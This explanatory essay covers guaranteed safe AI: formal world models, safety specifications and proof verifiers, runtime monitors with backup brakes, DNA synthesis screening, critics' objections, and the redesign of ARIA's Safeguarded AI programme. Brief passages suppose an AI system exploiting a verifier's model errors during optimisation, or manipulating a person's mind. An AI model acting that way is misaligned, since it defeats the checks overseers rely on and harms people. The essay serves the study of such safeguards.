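A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model is a formal model that predicts how the AI's actions affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

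In an invented example, an AI system controls a pump that drains a tank while rain falls into it. The water is 80 cm deep and its surface is 20 cm below the rim.

- World model: each minute, whatever happened before, the level rises by 1 cm with a probability of at most 1/3, and otherwise falls by 1 cm.
- Safety specification: the probability that the tank overflows before it is empty is at most one in a million.
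- Verifier: a program that checks the following proof.

Let k be the number of centimetres the water has risen since the start, and let V(k) = 2^(k−20).

1. At the rim, k is 20 and V is 1. Everywhere else in the tank V is positive.
2. V doubles when the level rises and halves when it falls. Its expected value a minute later is therefore at most 1/3 × 2V + 2/3 × V/2, which equals V.
3. Since V never increases on average, its average value at the end cannot exceed its value at the start, 2^−20. Every run that overflows ends with V at 1, so the probability of an overflow is at most 2^−20, or about 0.00000095.

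The function V is a certificate, and the verifier only has to confirm the first two steps. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann proposes training neural networks as certificates for systems that are too complicated for anyone to write a certificate by hand.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives the level numbers in brackets.

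| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None (0); a trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Machine-learned causal models that people test against scientists' own (2); causal models that experts have fully audited (3) | A model proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws (4); no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world (5) |
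| Safety specification (0–7) | None (0); human judges' intuitions (1); plain-language rules that an AI system interprets (2) | Handwritten formal rules for narrow properties (3); logic that relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts (4); AI-written parts that people have audited (5) | Handwritten rules for broad safety properties (6); everything people might want in every context (7) |
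| Verifier (0–10) | None (0); tests (1–3); fuzzing (4–5) | Sampling that would eventually cover every input (6–7); the same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered (8) | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure (9); the same, with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

If a hydrologist had audited the rainfall figures, the tank's world model and specification would both be at Level 3, and its proof would be at Level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above. But a Level 10 proof about a Level 1 simulator establishes only what happens in the simulator.

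### Adding the doubt about the premises

Let ε be the highest probability of harm that the proof allows if its premises are true, and let δ be the probability that at least one premise is false. Then

P(harm) = P(harm and all premises true) + P(harm and some premise false) ≤ ε + δ

The proof shows that the first term is at most ε. The second is at most δ because harm together with a false premise cannot be more likely than the false premise alone.

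For the tank, ε is about 0.000001. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of heavier rain than the world model allows, and nothing else is in doubt. The total risk is then at most 0.000001 + 0.05 = 0.050001, nearly all of which comes from doubt about the world model. Proving an ε a thousand times smaller would lower the bound only to 0.050000001, while a forecast that halved the 5% chance would lower it to 0.025001.

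The formula assumes that a false premise always leads to harm, which is only slightly pessimistic here. If heavy rain makes the level as likely to rise as to fall, the tank has an 80% chance of overflowing before it empties, because the water starts four times as far from the bottom as from the rim.

δ also grows with time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, it remains right for n steps with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 0.0001, this lower bound is about 95% for 500 steps but 37% for 10,000. They suggest letting an AI system run for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. This helps only if people check the world model between periods, because otherwise twenty periods of 500 steps carry the same risk as one of 10,000.

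### A vehicle with a backup brake

Dalrymple and colleagues describe, as one example, a self-driving car with a runtime monitor, which checks whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that takes over if they don't. The backup follows a smaller set of safety rules and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

A simplified case shows how a proof can cover such a vehicle without covering its AI. A warehouse vehicle drives towards a wall under the control of a neural network. Its motor can increase its speed by at most 1 metre per second each second, and its backup brake reduces the speed by at least 2. Let d be the distance to the wall in metres and v the speed in metres per second. Every half-second, the monitor leaves the neural network in control only if

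d ≥ 0.5v + 0.125 + (v + 0.5)² / 4

The first two terms on the right are the furthest the vehicle can travel in the next half-second, and the last is the distance the brake would need after that. At 4 metres per second, the right-hand side is about 7.2. If the wall is 8 metres away, the network stays in control. If it is 7 metres away, the monitor applies the brake and the vehicle stops within 4 metres.

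Like the proof for binary search, this proof uses an invariant, which is that the backup brake can still stop the vehicle before the wall at every check. Suppose this is true at one check. If the monitor leaves the network in control, the inequality ensures that it will still be true half a second later, whatever the network does. If the monitor applies the brake, the vehicle stops in time. The proof holds for a network of any size, even a malicious one, as long as the network cannot interfere with the monitor or the brake.

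In this model, a collision is impossible, so ε is zero and the risk is at most δ. The premises come from the motor's design, which limits its acceleration, from sensors that measure the distance and speed, and from brake tests that establish the stopping distance. Engineers can therefore estimate much of δ by experiment. For instance, 3,000 tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the brake fails less than about once in 1,000 uses, provided the tests resemble real use.

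The premises can still be false. If spilled oil halves the braking power, a vehicle that passes the check at 7.2 metres can be travelling at 4.5 metres per second half a second later, with 5.1 metres left and 10.1 metres needed to stop. A more conservative model would assume the weaker brake and require about 12.3 metres instead of 7.2. That premise is more likely to be true, but the vehicle would have to slow down earlier even on a dry floor. The monitor could also detect the oil by comparing the actual braking with the prediction, but only if the vehicle tests its brake before it needs to stop.

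### A DNA sequence of unknown effect

Dalrymple and colleagues also give the example of a system that decides which genetic sequences a laboratory may synthesize. For each sequence, it would have to verify that the risk of harmful applications is below a conservative limit. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help someone make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease.

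Nobody has such a world model. It would have to predict which molecules the sequence produces, what they do in human cells, how the body responds, and whether the result can spread. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and points out that about 40% of human RNA is still unknown.

Andrew Dickson, another critic, illustrates the gap with a 2022 simulation by University of Illinois researchers, which covered 20 minutes in the life of a stripped-down cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can affect it for years. A proof might not need that much detail, because a world model can leave out whatever does not affect the result, but someone would have to know what is safe to leave out for a sequence that has never existed.

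The premises about biology are also hard to test. Engineers can repeat a brake test thousands of times, but nobody can infect people with new viruses to find out how often a model is wrong. Data about known sequences help only as far as new sequences resemble them. A biologist who sets δ at 0.05 for such a model is therefore giving an opinion, and the resulting limit of 0.050001 is no more reliable than that opinion.

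An attacker can also keep submitting harmful designs until one passes, as with bad proofs. δ may be small for a random design, but it is close to 1 for a design that someone chose because the model is wrong about it. An AI system may also exploit the model's errors without intending harm, if it optimises a design for some other purpose and keeps whatever the verifier accepts.

Nor is there an obvious backup. A vehicle can stop, but no monitor can recall a pathogen after its release.

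Dalrymple and colleagues include a much narrower goal among the easier first steps, a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If biologists supply a list of forbidden sequences, the specification can require the machine to refuse them, and the proof has to cover only the comparison with the list and the machine that carries it out. This task is close to ordinary software verification. The proof gives no protection against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

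### What counts as a guarantee

Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, replies to critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, where she names Dickson's critique and Hatfield-Dodds's talk as the two most substantive. Dickson's main complaint, much like Fetzer's, is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the promised guarantees are about the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check part of its computer system, but the result did not cover the landing itself. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. About half of those missions have failed, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only to about 40%.

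Dickson also writes that most advocates expect proofs to reduce failure rates to effectively 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that this is unfair to the 2024 paper, whose specifications may themselves contain probabilities of harm. Dickson is right about Tegmark and Omohundro, who write as if harm could be made provably impossible, but Martinez Suñe is right about the 2024 paper, in which Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a limit that can be above zero. The reply does not address Dickson's other point, that figures for physical systems are estimates. A proof can establish ε, but δ has to be estimated, and δ makes up nearly all of the total in both the tank and the DNA example.

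### Physics, people and measurements

The critics' doubts about the world model are of several kinds, and the replies to them differ in strength.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that today's theories appear to be completely accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. This is a good answer, but it does not help with biology, where the difficulty is calculating the consequences of known laws. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the "immense computational complexity" of models derived from physics and suggest building them in layers, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as made of molecules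 and molecules as made of atoms.

Even a perfect theory needs data about the starting conditions. For the warehouse vehicle, these are one distance and one speed, but for a virus they include the state of a human body. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped a cubic millimetre of brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map contains roughly 57,000 cells and takes up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that cannot be worked out from physics alone. They would infer these facts from observations and allow for the remaining uncertainty, which widens the range of outcomes that the proof has to cover.

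People are harder still to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues would have the world model contain a set of possible behaviours rather than an exact prediction, and the proof would have to hold for all of them. For example, a model that assumes a pedestrian will keep walking in a straight line is often wrong, but one that lets her run in any direction at up to 10 metres per second almost never is. A car can still be safe under the second model if it slows down and leaves more room.

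The method breaks down when the danger is the AI system's effect on a person's mind. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce "a sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a set of reactions that is certain to include the real one. If the set includes every possible reaction, it will include a terrible reaction to every message, and the verifier will have to reject every message. If the set leaves out unlikely reactions, it may omit the one that a manipulative AI system is trying to produce. Conservative models are therefore useful where physical limits keep the possibilities few, as with a pedestrian's speed.

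Writing the specification raises a similar difficulty. Requiring that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials is much easier than requiring that a program connected to the internet never damages anyone else's system. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a distant database server, and proving that they cannot would require a formal model of that server. Dalrymple and colleagues note that developers can use a proxy for harm that is easier to measure, but that strong optimisation can satisfy the proxy and still cause harm.

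### Tampering and monitoring

Dickson asks how someone who buys a DNA synthesizer with a manufacturer's valid proof of safety can know that the machine they received matches the one in the proof. It may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden circuit, and looking for one could mean taking the machine apart. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the computers it runs on at all. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require continuous inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

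Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering by sensing changes in temperature, pressure or electric fields, and erases its cryptographic keys if someone interferes with it. A synthesizer could then refuse to work, or fail to identify itself to the other machines in its network. But they list a formal theory of tamper detection among the unsolved problems, and for provable security they want it to cover every physically possible attack. They also acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately trigger the defences to disable a machine. Ammann's 2026 plan also lists the buyer's question as an open research problem.

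The guarantees in guaranteed safe AI depend on premises, and a runtime monitor can detect that a premise has become false. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called runtime monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", which would be correct for an unconditional guarantee. How much monitoring reduces the risk depends on whether it detects the false premise before the harm happens and whether there is a safe state to return to. A car driving into unexpected fog can usually slow down and stop, but a monitor at a laboratory may have nothing to detect until people fall ill.

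### Help from AI, and assumptions everyone makes

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI would soon prove properties of programs far faster than people could. The AI-written proofs of 2026 have largely fulfilled this hope. Dickson had not disputed it, but he argued that the world model and the specification are the harder work. Experts had already spent millions of hours on them, and he thought AI systems no better than those experts might not change much.

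Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help. Language models could write world models as readable programs for experts to audit, suggest specifications, and find cases where two proposed specifications disagree. This help is valuable, but a proof kernel cannot check it. If an AI system writes a plausible but wrong model of the immune system, only experts or experiments can expose the mistake. Ammann accepts that the benefit of using AI for this work still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are.

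Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, more generally, that any approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it lets regulators and outsiders challenge the assumptions, but it doesn't make them any more likely to hold.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one working plan, while a safety proof has to cover every action the system might take. An AI system's knowledge of the world may also be in a form that nobody can turn into a readable model.

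### What happened to Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is applying these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024). Its central idea was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA wanted the kind of guarantees people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

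Much of that plan has changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained that general AI systems had improved faster than expected, so it made more sense to build better tools for them than to develop specialised AI systems. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job estimated to take people 2 to 17 weeks. Dalrymple remains a technical adviser. The table compares the original plan with the programme in mid-2026.

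| Part | Original plan | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs | One of three technical areas | Expanded and fully funded |
| Machine learning | £18 million, earmarked for fine-tuning AI systems | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Applications | AI for physical systems, with safety guarantees | Second funding round for physical systems dropped; first-round projects continue; new focus on cybersecurity |
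| Gatekeepers | International agreement to deploy powerful AI only through them | Ammann considers timely agreement less likely |

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a further reason for dropping the second round. The programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. This plan relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers false.

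The tools are meant to include a common language for combining different kinds of models, a database that can require a proof before it accepts a new entry, and ways for people to review what AI agents produce. One of Ammann's example specifications limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Her plan still includes physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, like the warehouse vehicle, once the tools are mature enough. For climate, epidemics and the economy, she suggests that verification may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness. That would be useful to scientists, but it would not establish a limit on harm, because a consistent model can still be wrong.

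In one of the first-round projects, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. The team is now working with companies to test applications. The models could serve as a world model, but a guarantee would also need a proof and a specification of harm, such as a limit on the probability that a hospital runs out of a drug.

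ARIA's latest funding call, which closed on 1 July 2026, asked for teams to build and verify security-critical components and for other teams to attack them. ARIA says it chose this focus because the threat is urgent. The focus also suits the method, because much of what a security proof has to model is software, which people can describe exactly. The attacks can test assumptions that the proofs leave out, as attacks on the seL4 helicopter did.

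Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to produce formally verified software, but not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI systems themselves. Verified software can stop an AI system from breaking into a power station's computers. But if the operators have given the AI system control of the station, its commands are authorised, and checking whether they are safe requires a world model of the station.
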